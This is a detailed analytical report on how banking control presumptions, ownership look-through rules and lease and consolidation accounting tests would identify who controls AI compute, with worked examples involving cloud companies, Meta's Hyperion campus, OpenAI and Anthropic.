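The process starts with a preliminary determination of control. The company then has 30 days to offer to end the relationship, apply for approval to keep it, or dispute the finding. If it doesn't respond, it loses the right to a hearing.

A company that disputes the finding must do so in writing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), it can describe all its ties to the other company, supply copies of the contracts and explain why they don't amount to control. If the company asks for a hearing and important facts are in dispute, the Federal Reserve must order a hearing or another suitable proceeding. It then weighs the evidence and issues a final order.

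There is no fixed list of facts that rebut a presumption. The Federal Reserve accepted that an investor may have less influence if someone else holds a majority of the votes. But it declined to exempt such cases, partly because the statute allows several companies to control the same one.

Formal proceedings are rare, according to Goodwin (2020). Investors usually treat the presumptions as firm limits, design their deals to stay below them, and ask Federal Reserve staff about doubtful cases. The figures in the table therefore affect deals mostly before they are signed.

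### An AI developer with 8% of a cloud company

None of these rules covers AI compute, but an example shows how they would apply. Suppose a cloud company earns $2 billion a year in revenue. An AI developer pays $1.3 billion of that, or 65%, and holds 8% of the cloud company's votes. The developer has no seat on its board and shares no executives with it.

The developer has 8% of the votes, so its limit is 10% of revenue, or $200 million here. It pays six and a half times that amount, so the business relationship creates a presumption of control. The limit would be $100 million with 12% of the votes and $40 million with 16%.

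The contract might create a second presumption if it let the developer stop the cloud company from offering a new service or building another data center, because the developer would then have a say over major decisions as well as over its own computing jobs. An ordinary order for computing time probably wouldn't create one.

The developer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that other customers would take its place. This might be convincing when chips are scarce, because the cloud company would lose little if the developer left. In a glut, the cloud company would depend far more on the developer for the same 65% of its revenue. Losing that revenue could ruin the company, so its managers would have a strong reason to do what the developer asked.

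If the developer sells all its shares, or cuts its stake to 4.9%, the presumption based on revenue disappears. The developer still pays $1.3 billion a year and runs the same jobs on the same chips.

The Federal Reserve could still look into a company with no stake, because it kept the power to find control on other facts. It singled out relationships that are hard to replace and necessary for core functions. But it said it generally doesn't expect to find control where no presumption applies. A customer with no shares would therefore probably not be found to control a cloud company, unless it also managed that company or consolidated its accounts.

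Conversely, the cloud company would be presumed to control the developer if it owned 8% of the developer and its bills made up half of the developer's yearly expenses. The rule counts business only if it is large for the target, here the developer. The Federal Reserve's *Control and Divestiture Proceedings* (2019), the proposal that preceded the rule, would also have counted business that was large for the investor.

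That change matters when the companies differ greatly in size. A small developer might own 6% of a data center company and spend half its budget there, while providing only 3% of the company's revenue. Under the proposal, the developer would have been presumed to control the much larger company. Commenters objected that a relationship can be vital to the investor without giving it any power over the target, and the Federal Reserve agreed.

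Meta holds 20% of the joint venture for its Hyperion campus. If that stake carries votes in proportion, this test would presume that Meta controls the venture once its business with the venture reaches 2% of the venture's revenue. Meta's rent is probably most of that revenue, so Meta would face a presumption of control despite its minority stake. Blue Owl's funds, with 80%, would have control under the statute itself. If Meta kept the leases but held no shares, its rent would not trigger the presumption.

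### Would the test suit AI compute?

The best reason to borrow the banking test is that it takes into account how much a company depends on a shareholder. In the 8% example, a register with a 25% ownership threshold would probably not list anyone connected with the developer, but a Federal Reserve examiner would see that a shareholder could take away most of the company's income. Federal Financial Analytics' *BHC/Bank Control Criteria* (2020) described a similar concern in banking, where the rule would make it easier for banks to invest in financial technology firms, provided their stakes were small and they didn't want to become major customers.

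Some commenters objected that the Federal Reserve was confusing influence over a business relationship with influence over a company. This objection is weaker for compute because the business relationship includes the use of the chips. A developer that chooses which jobs run on most of a cloud company's chips has a good deal of control over compute, even if the company's managers ignore its views on everything else.

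To learn only who uses the chips, it would be simpler to ask how many each customer rents. The banking test is useful for judging whether a large customer could also influence who gets to use the rest, for example by pressing the cloud company not to serve a rival.

The practical problem is finding out how much each investor pays the company, what the contracts allow and who proposed each director. The Federal Reserve can examine the banks it supervises and require regular reports from them. Investors who want to avoid becoming bank holding companies by accident also have a reason to consult its staff. A researcher studying a private cloud company has none of these advantages.

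The revenue figures are also annual and normally come from the previous financial year's accounts. A developer could sign a contract for a whole cluster in January and not appear in those accounts until a year later. If either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, the developer might have left by then.

An agency could adapt the test to cover customers without shares by removing the 5% minimum stake. The Federal Reserve kept a minimum for contractual restrictions because they are normal in loans and commercial agreements, and it didn't want to treat every lender as a controller. The same difficulty would arise with compute, because a cloud company's electricity supplier could be presumed to control the company if business worth 10% of its expenses were enough by itself. A version for compute might therefore drop the minimum for customers but keep it for suppliers and lenders.

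Critics have long complained that control decisions are hard to predict. According to the Federal Reserve (2020), reviews before 2020 often followed precedents that neither companies nor the public could see. Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve Signals Long-Overdue Re-examination of BHC Act Control Framework* argued that the old standards had blocked investment in banks and slowed banks' investment in financial technology. An older policy statement in the Federal Reserve's *Board Interpretations of Regulation Y* justified the case-by-case approach on the grounds that business arrangements were too complex for rigid rules to cover them all.

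The 2020 rule addressed much of this criticism, and an agency that copied it would start with published figures. The Federal Reserve keeps some discretion, because it can find control even when none of the rule's presumptions applies. White & Case's *Federal Reserve Finalizes Rule Updating Controlling Influence Framework* (2020) warned that the rule's value would therefore depend on how closely the Federal Reserve's staff followed it.

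The figures would need to be reconsidered for cloud companies. At least one commenter wanted the limits on business relationships to be 50%, 33% and 25% instead of 10%, 5% and 2%. The Federal Reserve kept the lower limits because they broadly matched its past practice with banks, and there is no such record for cloud companies. Low limits could also lead to many companies being presumed to control the same one. If six developers each held 5% of a cloud company and each provided 15% of its revenue, all six would be presumed to control it.

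## Tracing control through chains of companies to a person, foundation or state

A large cluster, like Chipco's, can sit several companies below the party that controls it. Any percentage-based test therefore needs a way to calculate a stake held through those layers. Lawyers and regulators use at least three methods, which can give opposite answers about the same companies.

### Three ways to carry a stake down a chain

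Suppose an AI lab, L, holds part of its interest in S, a special-purpose vehicle that owns chips, through other companies.

**Multiply and add.** Multiply the percentages along each path from L down to S, then add the paths together. With one layer of companies in between, the formula is:

*L's stake in S = L's direct stake + the sum, over all companies in between, of (L's stake in that company × that company's stake in S)*

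The EU will use this method for its 25% ownership threshold from July 2027, according to the regulation on EUR-Lex. JD Supra's *Changes in Beneficial Ownership rules under the new EU Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* gives the example of a person who owns 15% of a company through one chain and 15% through another. The total is 30%, so the person counts as a beneficial owner.

**The 50 Percent Rule** comes from US sanctions. The Treasury freezes the property of people and companies on its sanctions lists, and this rule extends the freeze to companies that they own. If L were a sanctioned party, the rule would work like this:

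1. Start a list with L on it.
2. Add any company in which the parties on the list together own 50% or more.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new. The rule covers S if S is on the list.

A company on the list is treated as wholly covered, so its stakes in other companies count in full. If L owns 49% of a company, none of that company's stakes count. Only ownership matters under the rule, so the power to appoint a board doesn't trigger it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, adopted the same 50% threshold for its Affiliates Rule.

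**Majority control** counts L as controlling everything its subsidiary holds:

1. Start a group with L in it.
2. Add any company in which the group holds more than half of the votes, and repeat until nothing changes.
3. Add up the stakes in S that the group's members hold.

The result is a percentage, which a regulator can compare with any threshold. German practice is close to this. Deloitte Legal explains that the holder's stake must exceed 50% at every level, and that a company may add direct and indirect stakes but not multiply them.

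Suppose a listed party, L, owns 40% of S directly and 45% of a fund, F, which owns the other 60% of S. Multiplying the stakes along each chain and adding the results gives L 40% + (45% × 60%) = 67% of S. Under the 50 Percent Rule, however, F is not covered because L owns less than half of it. Only L's direct 40% of S therefore counts, so S is not covered either.

In case B, a listed party, L, owns 50% of a holding company, H, which owns 50% of S. Multiplying the two stakes gives L a 25% interest in S. But the 50 Percent Rule treats H as listed because L owns 50% of it, and then treats S as listed because H owns 50% of S.

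| | Case A: 40% directly, plus 45% of a fund with 60% | Case B: 50% of a company with 50% | Case C: 51% of a company with 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply and add | 67% | 25% | 26% |
| 50 Percent Rule | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Majority control | 40% | 0%, because half is not a majority | 51% |

In case A, L would receive 67 cents of every dollar that S and F pay out. Whether L controls S depends on who owns the other 55% of F, which none of the three methods considers when calculating L's stake. If a single pension fund owns that 55%, it controls F, F outvotes everybody else at S, and L can lose every vote despite receiving two thirds of the income. If hundreds of small investors own the 55% and rarely vote, L probably runs both companies.

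Case B has a similar gap. If a single partner owns the other half of H, L can block H's decisions but can't force any through. The 50 Percent Rule would cover H if either partner were under sanctions. That suits a rule meant to keep money away from sanctioned people, but it would be a poor way to decide who runs a cluster, because neither partner can force a decision alone.

Multiplying ownership stakes understates control in long chains. If L owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of another, and so on for four links, L's multiplied stake in the last company is only 6.8%, but L can still choose the board at every level. An owner could therefore stay under a 25% threshold by adding companies to the chain.

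The EU regulation also checks for control separately, which catches such an owner because anyone who controls each company in a chain also controls the company at the bottom. A further provision covers chains that mix control with smaller stakes. Suppose Priya owns 60% of a company that holds 30% of a chip vehicle, while Tom owns 30% of a company that holds 60% of it. Multiplying the stakes gives each of them 18%, which is below the threshold. Both would still count as beneficial owners under the regulation, Priya because she controls a large shareholder and Tom because he has a large stake in the company that controls the vehicle.

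Until the regulation applies, who counts as a beneficial owner can depend on the country. According to the law firm William Fry, member states have calculated indirect ownership inconsistently. Someone asked the EBA, the EU's banking authority, whether the older directive called for multiplying the shares along the chain or examining control at each link.

### Why 2% can carry as much power as 49%

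All three methods treat a bigger stake as at least as good as a smaller one, but a bigger share of the votes doesn't always give a shareholder more power. Suppose Ana has 49% of the votes in a cloud company, Ben has 49% and Cleo has 2%. A decision needs more than half the votes, so no shareholder can pass one alone, but any two can, including Ana and Cleo with 51%. All three shareholders therefore have equal power to pass decisions.

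The Shapley-Shubik power index, a measure from game theory, quantifies each shareholder's voting power. If shareholders join a coalition one at a time, the one whose votes take the total past half is decisive. The index is the fraction of all possible orders in which a shareholder is decisive. The three shareholders here can join in six orders, and the second to join is always decisive. Each is second in two of them, so each has a power of one third.

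Small trades can then shift a lot of power. If Ana buys one percentage point from Ben, she has 50%, and her power rises from one third to two thirds because nobody can pass anything without her. If she buys another point from him, she has 51% and all of the power, even though Ben still owns 47% of the company.

A register with a 25% threshold would list Ana and Ben in the original example, but not Cleo. Leaving her out would probably be right if Ana and Ben were old partners who always voted together. The index treats every order as equally likely, which is a strong assumption about people who know each other.

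The index also helps with case A. Suppose eleven investors each own 5% of F, alongside L's 45%. L then needs the votes of two of them. It is decisive in 9 of the 12 places it can take in the order, so it has 75% of the power in F. Since F holds a majority of S, L has 75% of the power there too. If one investor owned the whole 55%, L's power would be zero, but multiplying the stakes would still give 67%.

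*The power of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2020) extended the index to chains of companies. In an example like the paper's, Birch owns 40% of a company, and Cedar and Dune own 30% each. Cedar and another investor, Elm, each own half of Dune. Cedar has an even chance of prevailing at Dune, which would give it a bloc of 60% and outright control of the company. If Elm prevails instead, any two of the three shareholders can form a majority, so Cedar's power is one third. Cedar's overall power is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓ = ⅔.

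Birch and Elm have one sixth of the power each, even though multiplying the stakes gives Birch 40% of the company and Elm only 15%. Mizuno and colleagues stressed that the measure describes a shareholder's potential to control decisions, which the shareholder may never use. They also acknowledged that researchers disagree about how useful such indices are for companies, whose shareholders are more varied than, say, the members of a parliament.

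### Companies that own each other

Some ownership chains loop back on themselves. Suppose L owns 40% of company P, P owns 50% of Q, and Q owns 20% of P. L owns 40% of P directly and another 40% × 50% × 20% = 4% through Q. Each further pass around the loop adds a tenth of the previous amount (0.4%, then 0.04%), so L's total stake in P is 40% ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 44.4%. The total exceeds 40% because P indirectly owns a tenth of itself, and the outside owners share that tenth.

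Control is harder to calculate when companies own shares in each other in a loop. If companies P and Q each hold most of the other's votes, no outsider has a majority in either, so a trace that starts from the chips ends at two boards that can re-elect each other. Some legal systems limit this. Delaware, for example, doesn't let a subsidiary vote the shares it holds in its parent.

Circular payments, which are more familiar in AI, are different from circular holdings. Nvidia and AMD both bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 while also supplying it with chips, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Money goes from supplier to customer and back, but this would be a circular holding only if Anthropic also owned part of the suppliers.

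*The Network of Global Corporate Control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011), the best-known attempt to trace control across the whole economy, had to deal with many such loops. It took 43,060 multinational companies from a 2007 database and followed every ownership link up and down from them, producing a network of about 600,000 companies and shareholders joined by about a million ownership ties.

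They then gave full control of each company to its majority shareholder, and credited that shareholder with the company's revenue and whatever the company controlled. When companies own shares in one another in a loop, this calculation counts the same revenue repeatedly, so they corrected for this. They also tried rules that left minority shareholders with some control, and found that control was similarly concentrated.

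Control was much more concentrated than revenue. *Corporate power and global value chains*, a later review, reports that 737 shareholders held about 80% of it. At the centre was a core of 1,318 companies, each with ties to about 20 others on average. Together, these companies owned around three quarters of the shares in the core. Vitali and colleagues calculated that 147 companies in the core held nearly 40% of the control over all the multinationals' revenue, and called this group an economic "super-entity".

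The phrase overstates what the study found. Vitali and colleagues wrote that no research had shown the group acting as a bloc. Most of its leading members were banks and fund managers. The Society Pages' *Network Map of Largest Global Capitalists* lists Barclays first, followed by Capital Group and the parent company of Fidelity. Such firms hold many of their shares for clients, and it is debatable how far they try to run the companies they invest in.

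Mizuno and colleagues criticised the method more directly. In the Birch and Cedar example, the method would give Cedar no control because Cedar has no majority anywhere, even though it is the most powerful shareholder. They applied their own index to 2016 data on 49 million companies and 69 million shareholders. On this index, financial institutions had less power than in the earlier work, while governments had more, because states often hold scattered stakes that amount to control only when added together.

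*The flow of corporate control in the global ownership network* (Mizuno, Doi and Kurizaki, 2023), a follow-up by the same team, measures how much influence shareholders in the middle of a chain have. This is closer to what a compute researcher needs, since the operator of a cluster is often in the middle.

It would be hard to do the same for AI compute. These studies start from an ownership database, and many of the companies set up to own chips are private and disclose little. The data also go out of date quickly. Merrill Lynch was tenth on the 2011 list, but Bank of America had bought it more than two years before the study came out. A map of compute that was equally out of date would miss most of the clusters in use today.

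### Where the trace ends

Many large companies have no controlling owner. Mizuno and colleagues cite research showing that in 2012 more than half of the world's listed companies had no shareholder with over 20% of the votes. In 2015 the three biggest managers of index funds were together the largest owner of 88% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, but their stakes rarely went above 10%. Microsoft and Amazon are in this position. Tracing the ownership of one of their clusters leads to millions of savers who have no say over it.

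At several other big holders of compute, one party can choose most of the board, and the share of the stock it owns is a poor guide to who that is:

| Company | Who can choose most of the board | That party's share of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% (2025) |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | About 6% together (2025) |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About half, before the 2026 share sale |
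| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | 26% |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One share, with no claim on profits |

#### Founders with extra votes

Founders usually keep control by giving themselves shares with ten votes each and selling one-vote shares to the public. If a founder holds all the ten-vote shares, and these make up a fraction *b* of all shares, the founder has a majority of the votes when 10*b* is greater than 1 − *b*. This is true when *b* is more than one eleventh, so 9.1% of the shares is enough. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

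Meta's 2025 filings show that Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, Page and Brin together held slightly more than half. Neither had a majority alone, so if the two disagreed, the other shareholders would decide.

Tracing ownership to a founder doesn't always put the founder's name on a data center's entry. Meta owns 20% of the joint venture for its Hyperion campus. Multiplying that stake by Zuckerberg's share of Meta's votes gives 12%, and multiplying it by his share of Meta's stock gives less than 3%. A majority-control test credits him with Meta's full 20%. All three figures are below the 25% threshold, even though a company he controls leases the whole campus.

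Musk has more control at SpaceX. Before the company's share sale in June 2026, he held 12.3% of the one-vote shares and 93.6% of the ten-vote shares, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). Those figures imply that he owned about half the company. The holders of ten-vote shares also elect most of the board by themselves, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, so he cannot lose either job unless he votes for his own removal, as Fortune (2026) reported.

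Every method of tracing control of SpaceX's Colossus clusters therefore leads to Elon Musk. But his votes don't determine what Anthropic runs on the capacity it rents from SpaceX. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put that rental contract at $1.25 billion a month.

#### OpenAI and its foundation

Of the OpenAI shareholders described in *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), Microsoft has the largest stake, at 27%. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has 26%, but it can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A trace based only on shares would lead to Microsoft or to nobody, rather than to the foundation.

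The OpenAI Foundation would keep its power over OpenAI even if it sold its whole stake, because that power comes from special "Class N" stock (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*). At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*. A percentage test would record the sale of that stake as the end of the foundation's interest in OpenAI, even though its control would not have changed.

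A foundation has no shareholders, so the next step in tracing control is its board. Many of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company it oversees. One exception is Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee and serves only on its board. That committee can stop the release of a model, which gives it a power over OpenAI's use of compute that does not come from shares.

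The EU regulation has a separate rule for foundations and similar bodies. Under this rule, the beneficial owners are the founders, the members of the management and supervisory bodies, the beneficiaries and anyone else in control. If the beneficiaries aren't particular people, the entry describes them as a class. That description would not help identify who controls a foundation whose mission is to benefit all of humanity.

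Appointment rights can also be weaker in practice than on paper. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then had full authority over the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. A look-through that day would have ended with the directors who removed him. After pressure from employees and investors, Altman returned four days later, and most of those directors left the board.

#### Anthropic's founders and its trust

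At Anthropic, tracing shareholder votes leads to a different party than tracing board appointments. The company's seven co-founders own an LLC that holds a single "Class F" share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. Another single share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are financially disinterested, elect a majority of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In practice, the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' LLC decides who fills the other three seats.

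The public's ordinary shares have 49.9% of the general vote between them, but no power on the Shapley-Shubik index, because the founders' share always wins. Anthropic tells investors much the same in its filing. If most of the co-founders can't agree on how to vote their share, however, it follows the split among the ordinary shares, and the public's votes decide the matter.

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, as Zinner reported from the final prospectus. Both hold Class N shares, which at Anthropic have no vote on general matters. At OpenAI, Class N shares control the board. The filing lists about 240 million ordinary shares for each Anthropic co-founder, which works out to around 1.4% of the company, roughly a tenth of what Amazon or Google owns.

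If the seven founders have equal shares in the LLC, look-through multiplication gives each of them about 7% of the votes. None has a majority of the LLC either, so nobody would meet a simple 25% test. The EU text avoids this problem by counting a majority of votes held by people acting together and, separately, the right to appoint most of a board. An entry based on those rules would probably include all seven founders and the trustees.

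If a company sets up a trust, EU rules count that company's own beneficial owners among the trust's. Anthropic states in its filing that it created the trust. Under a literal reading of the rules, the search would go from Anthropic to the trust and back to Anthropic.

It is also uncertain how much the trust could do against the founders' wishes. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. The founders' special share lapses if the number of founders in the LLC stays below three for 90 days, which would leave the trust as the strongest party. The trustees choose their own successors. Before the share sale, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was not public, so outsiders couldn't check how anyone might dissolve the trust.

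Whether the founders or the trust control the company depends on the decision. The founders' votes matter most for a sale of the company. The board matters more for signing a contract for another cluster, and the trust picks most of the board. Stokel-Walker noted that the prospectus doesn't make clear who would have the final say over releasing a dangerous model.

#### States

A trace can also end at a government, usually through a state-owned company or a sovereign fund, which invests a country's money. Mizuno and colleagues describe a Chinese state company that owns 40% of the firm that runs the Philippine power grid. Senators in the Philippines worried that China could switch off the grid in a conflict. The 50 Percent Rule would not attribute the firm to China, because the stake is below 50%.

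States also back AI companies. Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, the Public Investment Fund, set up the AI company Humain in 2025, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chaired both at the launch. A test that requires a natural person would presumably identify the crown prince, as someone who controls the company without owning it. In a country where ministers change at elections, the same test would identify a different person every few years while the state stayed in control.

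When a state controls a company, an export official needs to know which state. The EU regulation doesn't directly require companies to name it, because a beneficial owner must be an individual. The regulation also exempts many public bodies from reporting, although a commercial AI company probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption. A tracing rule for compute could allow an entry such as "the government of Saudi Arabia".

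### Does it help to name the chief executive?

For Microsoft, falling back on a senior manager would mean naming its chief executive, Satya Nadella. This would be of some use, because a chief executive has much more influence over which products get the chips than a fund manager with 8% of the shares. At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates normally makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker. A regulator that wants to stop a training run quickly would do well to contact the chief executive first.

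Registers are useful for identifying people who would otherwise stay hidden. A fallback entry naming Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, does not do this, because the company's website already names him. The entry also omits who could replace him, and control often depends on that power. Musk, also a chief executive, can lose his job only by his own vote, whereas Microsoft's board could dismiss Nadella at any time. A register that listed both men simply as "beneficial owner" would not show this difference.

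Fallback names can also go out of date quickly. EU companies have 28 days to report a change. Within that time, a company could dismiss its chief executive, appoint a replacement and reinstate the original one, as OpenAI did in 2023, without any of this appearing in the register.

The fallback is most misleading for vehicles like Chipco, which may share its hired director with dozens of other companies. Someone looking for hidden concentration by searching a register for repeated names could easily mistake that director for the owner of dozens of clusters.

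## Leases, cloud contracts and special-purpose vehicles

Tracing a company's shareholders doesn't identify its tenants. The operator, the cloud tenant and the AI developer hold no shares in Chipco, so even a complete trace of its owners would miss the party that chooses every job run in the data centre.

These contracts cover a great deal of compute. By the end of March 2026, Meta had signed about $183 billion of leases that had not yet begun, for data centers, colocation space and some network infrastructure, according to its *Quarterly report on Form 10-Q* (2026). It had another $238 billion of non-cancelable commitments, mostly for rented cloud capacity and for servers, data centers and consumer devices.

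Accounting standards already include two tests of control that a party can meet without owning shares. The lease test identifies who controls the use of an asset, and the variable-interest test identifies who controls a company when votes are a poor guide. The standards include these tests because investors would underestimate what a company owed if it could rent everything it used and leave the rent out of its accounts.

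### The lease test, step by step

Most countries outside the United States use a standard called IFRS 16 for leases, and American companies use a similar one, ASC 842. Under the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 16 Leases*, a contract contains a lease if it meets four conditions:

1. There is an identified asset, such as a particular building or server.
2. The supplier has no real right to substitute a different one.
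3. The customer gets substantially all of the economic benefit from using it.
4. The customer has the right to direct its use.

If a contract fails any of these, the customer is buying a service and the supplier keeps control of the asset.

A contract usually identifies an asset by name or number. Deloitte's *3.3 Identified Asset*, part of the accounting firm's guide to the American rules, contrasts a contract for "Server ABC123" with one for any server that meets a specification. The second contract can still identify an asset if the supplier has only one server that meets the specification. This could easily happen with AI, because a supplier may have only one cluster large enough for a particular training run.

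Part of a larger asset also counts if it is physically distinct, like one floor of a building. A percentage of a shared pool counts only if it is nearly the whole pool. Deloitte generally uses a 90% threshold, so 93% of a pipeline's capacity counts but 26% doesn't.

Suppliers often reserve the right to swap equipment, but that right is real only if they could use it throughout the contract and would profit from doing so. In 2023 the committee that interprets the international standards considered a ten-year contract for 100 electric bus batteries. The supplier could replace any battery, but it would have to compensate the customer for the disruption, and it wouldn't gain from replacing one less than three years old. The committee concluded that the right was not real. A right to replace broken equipment doesn't count either, and a customer who can't easily tell whether a right is real must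 assume it isn't.

The customer can benefit economically by using, holding or subleasing the asset, but must have a right to what it produces. The same committee considered an electricity retailer that agreed to pay a wind farm a fixed price per megawatt and receive the market price in exchange. The retailer bore the price risk for 20 years but had no right to any of the farm's electricity, so it had no lease. By the same logic, betting on the price of computing time doesn't give an investor control of any chips.

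Directing the use of an asset means deciding how and for what purpose it is used. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 16 IE*, a set of worked examples, describes two customers who each take a whole ship sailed by the owner's crew. The first books a single voyage under a contract that fixes the cargo, ports and dates. This customer has no lease because it has no decisions left to make about how the ship is used. The second has the ship for five years and chooses the cargo, ports and sailing times. This customer has a lease, even though the owner bars it from carrying hazardous materials or entering pirate waters, because those limits only protect the owner. A cloud company's ban on using its chips for cyberattacks would probably count as the same sort of limit.

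Running and maintaining an asset, or controlling physical access to it, is not enough to establish control over its use. Deloitte's *3.4 Right to Control the Use of the Identified Asset* explains that under the older American rules, a customer who controlled access to equipment and took more than a minor share of its output could have a lease. ASC 842 ended this. A homeowner can stop anyone from reaching the solar panels on the roof, but the company that owns the panels may still decide how they are used. Similarly, a colocation firm may hold the keys to a server room while another company decides how the servers are used.

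### Four ways to rent computing

Suppose an AI developer rents a building with power and cooling but no computers. The developer has a lease of the building because the address identifies it, the landlord can't move the developer elsewhere, and the developer has sole use of it and decides what goes on inside.

Who maintains the site does not affect who controls the compute. Morgan Lewis' *Data Center Lease Considerations* describes some leases in which the landlord maintains the building and its systems while the tenant maintains its own premises, and others in which the tenant hires one of the landlord's affiliates to run the site day to day. The developer brings its own chips, so it controls them through title and the building through the lease.

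With **rented space for the tenant's own servers**, the result depends more on the details. A locked, numbered cage is physically distinct, so it is probably an identified asset, but space for 200 racks wherever the provider has room may not be. Deloitte gives the example of a warehouse that stores 1,000 of a customer's pallets, has room for 10,000 and can cheaply move them around, so there is no identified asset. Racks of AI chips are much harder to move than pallets, so a provider's right to relocate them would often be worthless in practice.

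Whether a colocation customer leases its floor space matters little for tracing who controls compute. Morgan Lewis' *Activating the Colo Model* (2026) says that colocation customers typically keep control of their own equipment. It is harder to identify whom the customer serves, because some customers are neoclouds, which sell the use of their chips to others. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* counts neoclouds among the growing groups of colocation tenants.

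The lease test is most useful for a **dedicated cluster on a multi-year contract**. Suppose a neocloud owns 20,000 chips and promises all of them to one developer for four years. The contract names the site, the neocloud may replace only faulty machines, and the developer runs whatever it likes. This looks like a lease of the chips, and it closely resembles a worked example in which a customer has an identified server for three years and decides which data to store on it.

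The neocloud might reserve the right to move the developer to another cluster. For that right to count, the neocloud would have to own or be able to find a suitable cluster, and to gain more from the move than it cost. Accountants assessed the bus batteries one by one because each worked without the others. They would probably assess a cluster as a whole because its chips depend on each other during a large job. A right to swap single servers would then not amount to a right to swap the cluster.

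The developer would not have a lease on the same 20,000 chips if its contract instead required the neocloud to run a fixed workload on a fixed schedule. It would take everything the cluster produced but, like the customer with the single voyage, it would have ordered results rather than machines.

An on-demand cloud contract almost never contains a lease, because the supplier controls how the chips are used. The customer pays for an hour of computing on any suitable machine, and the supplier chooses the machine, moves work between machines and sells idle hours to other customers.

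That answer is reasonable for a company that rents eight chips for an afternoon. It is less reasonable for a developer that rents 10,000 on demand to train a large model, because the developer alone decides what those chips compute. Relying on the lease test would be a mistake when deciding who must test a model for dangerous abilities or who is using chips from abroad. Export rules on remote access have to cover use from abroad separately.

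### The variable-interest test

The lease test identifies who controls the use of the chips, not who controls Chipco. American accountants use another standard, ASC 810, to decide when one company must consolidate another, which means including the other's assets and debts in its own accounts. Usually, a company consolidates another if it holds a majority of the votes.

Votes are a poor guide to some special-purpose vehicles. A vehicle may have too little equity to support itself, or its shareholders may have no real say. Accountants call such a company a variable interest entity. The FASB's *ASU 2015-02* (2015), an update from the board that writes American accounting rules, sets two conditions for controlling one:

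- **Power:** the party can direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance.
- **Exposure:** the party must absorb losses, or has a right to receive benefits, that could potentially be significant to the entity.

To meet the test, a party needs both power and exposure. Chipco's lenders could lose billions of dollars but can't run Chipco while it keeps paying them, so they have exposure without power. A hired director who makes decisions for a small fixed fee has power without exposure.

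The test used to depend only on exposure. Until an update in 2009, a company consolidated a variable interest entity if it would bear most of the expected losses or receive most of the expected returns, according to PwC's *New consolidation Standard* (2014). The FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009) added the power condition and made the exposure condition easy to meet. Several parties can now meet the exposure condition for the same vehicle, so which of them consolidates it usually depends on power.

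That makes the exposure condition much easier to meet than the lease test's requirement for substantially all of the benefit. Identifying who has power can be harder. If two unrelated parties must agree on the decisions that matter most, neither controls the entity. If they direct different activities, the accountant has to work out which activity most affects the entity's performance, and whoever directs that activity has the power. Deloitte's *On the Radar* (2024) suggests that the variable-interest test may lead to consolidation more often than the voting test, because showing that a party has more power than the others is easier than showing that it has absolute power.

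### Meta's Hyperion campus

The accounting tests give different results for Hyperion in Louisiana. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the joint venture and Meta owns 20%, but Meta will lease the whole campus.

The leases begin in 2029 with initial terms of four years, for which Meta has committed to about $12.3 billion of rent. Meta can renew them for a total of up to 20 years. The initial terms are short compared with most leases to the largest cloud companies, which usually run for at least ten years, according to Bisnow.

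Meta made the short lease term acceptable to investors by guaranteeing the campus's value for the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves a property and certain other conditions are met, it must pay any shortfall between the property's market value and a guaranteed amount. For example, if a building guaranteed at $5 billion were worth $3 billion when Meta left, Meta would owe up to $2 billion. The guaranteed amounts total about $28 billion and fall over time. Meta considers a payment unlikely and has recorded no liability for it.

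The guarantee set off a bidding war among lenders, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). Meta announced in October 2025 that investors including the bond manager PIMCO had bought debt in the deal.

Meta therefore easily meets the exposure condition. It put its maximum loss at $46 billion, well above the $27 billion the campus is expected to cost to develop. The $46 billion includes the guarantee, the rent, what Meta has already invested and what it still has to contribute. Under the rule before 2009, exposure alone would have determined whether Meta had to consolidate the venture.

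Whether Meta has power over the venture is disputed. Meta argues that the decisions that most affect the venture's economic performance are those about remarketing the campus, such as finding new tenants and selling individual properties. Meta doesn't control those decisions, so it doesn't consolidate the venture or put the venture's debt on its balance sheet.

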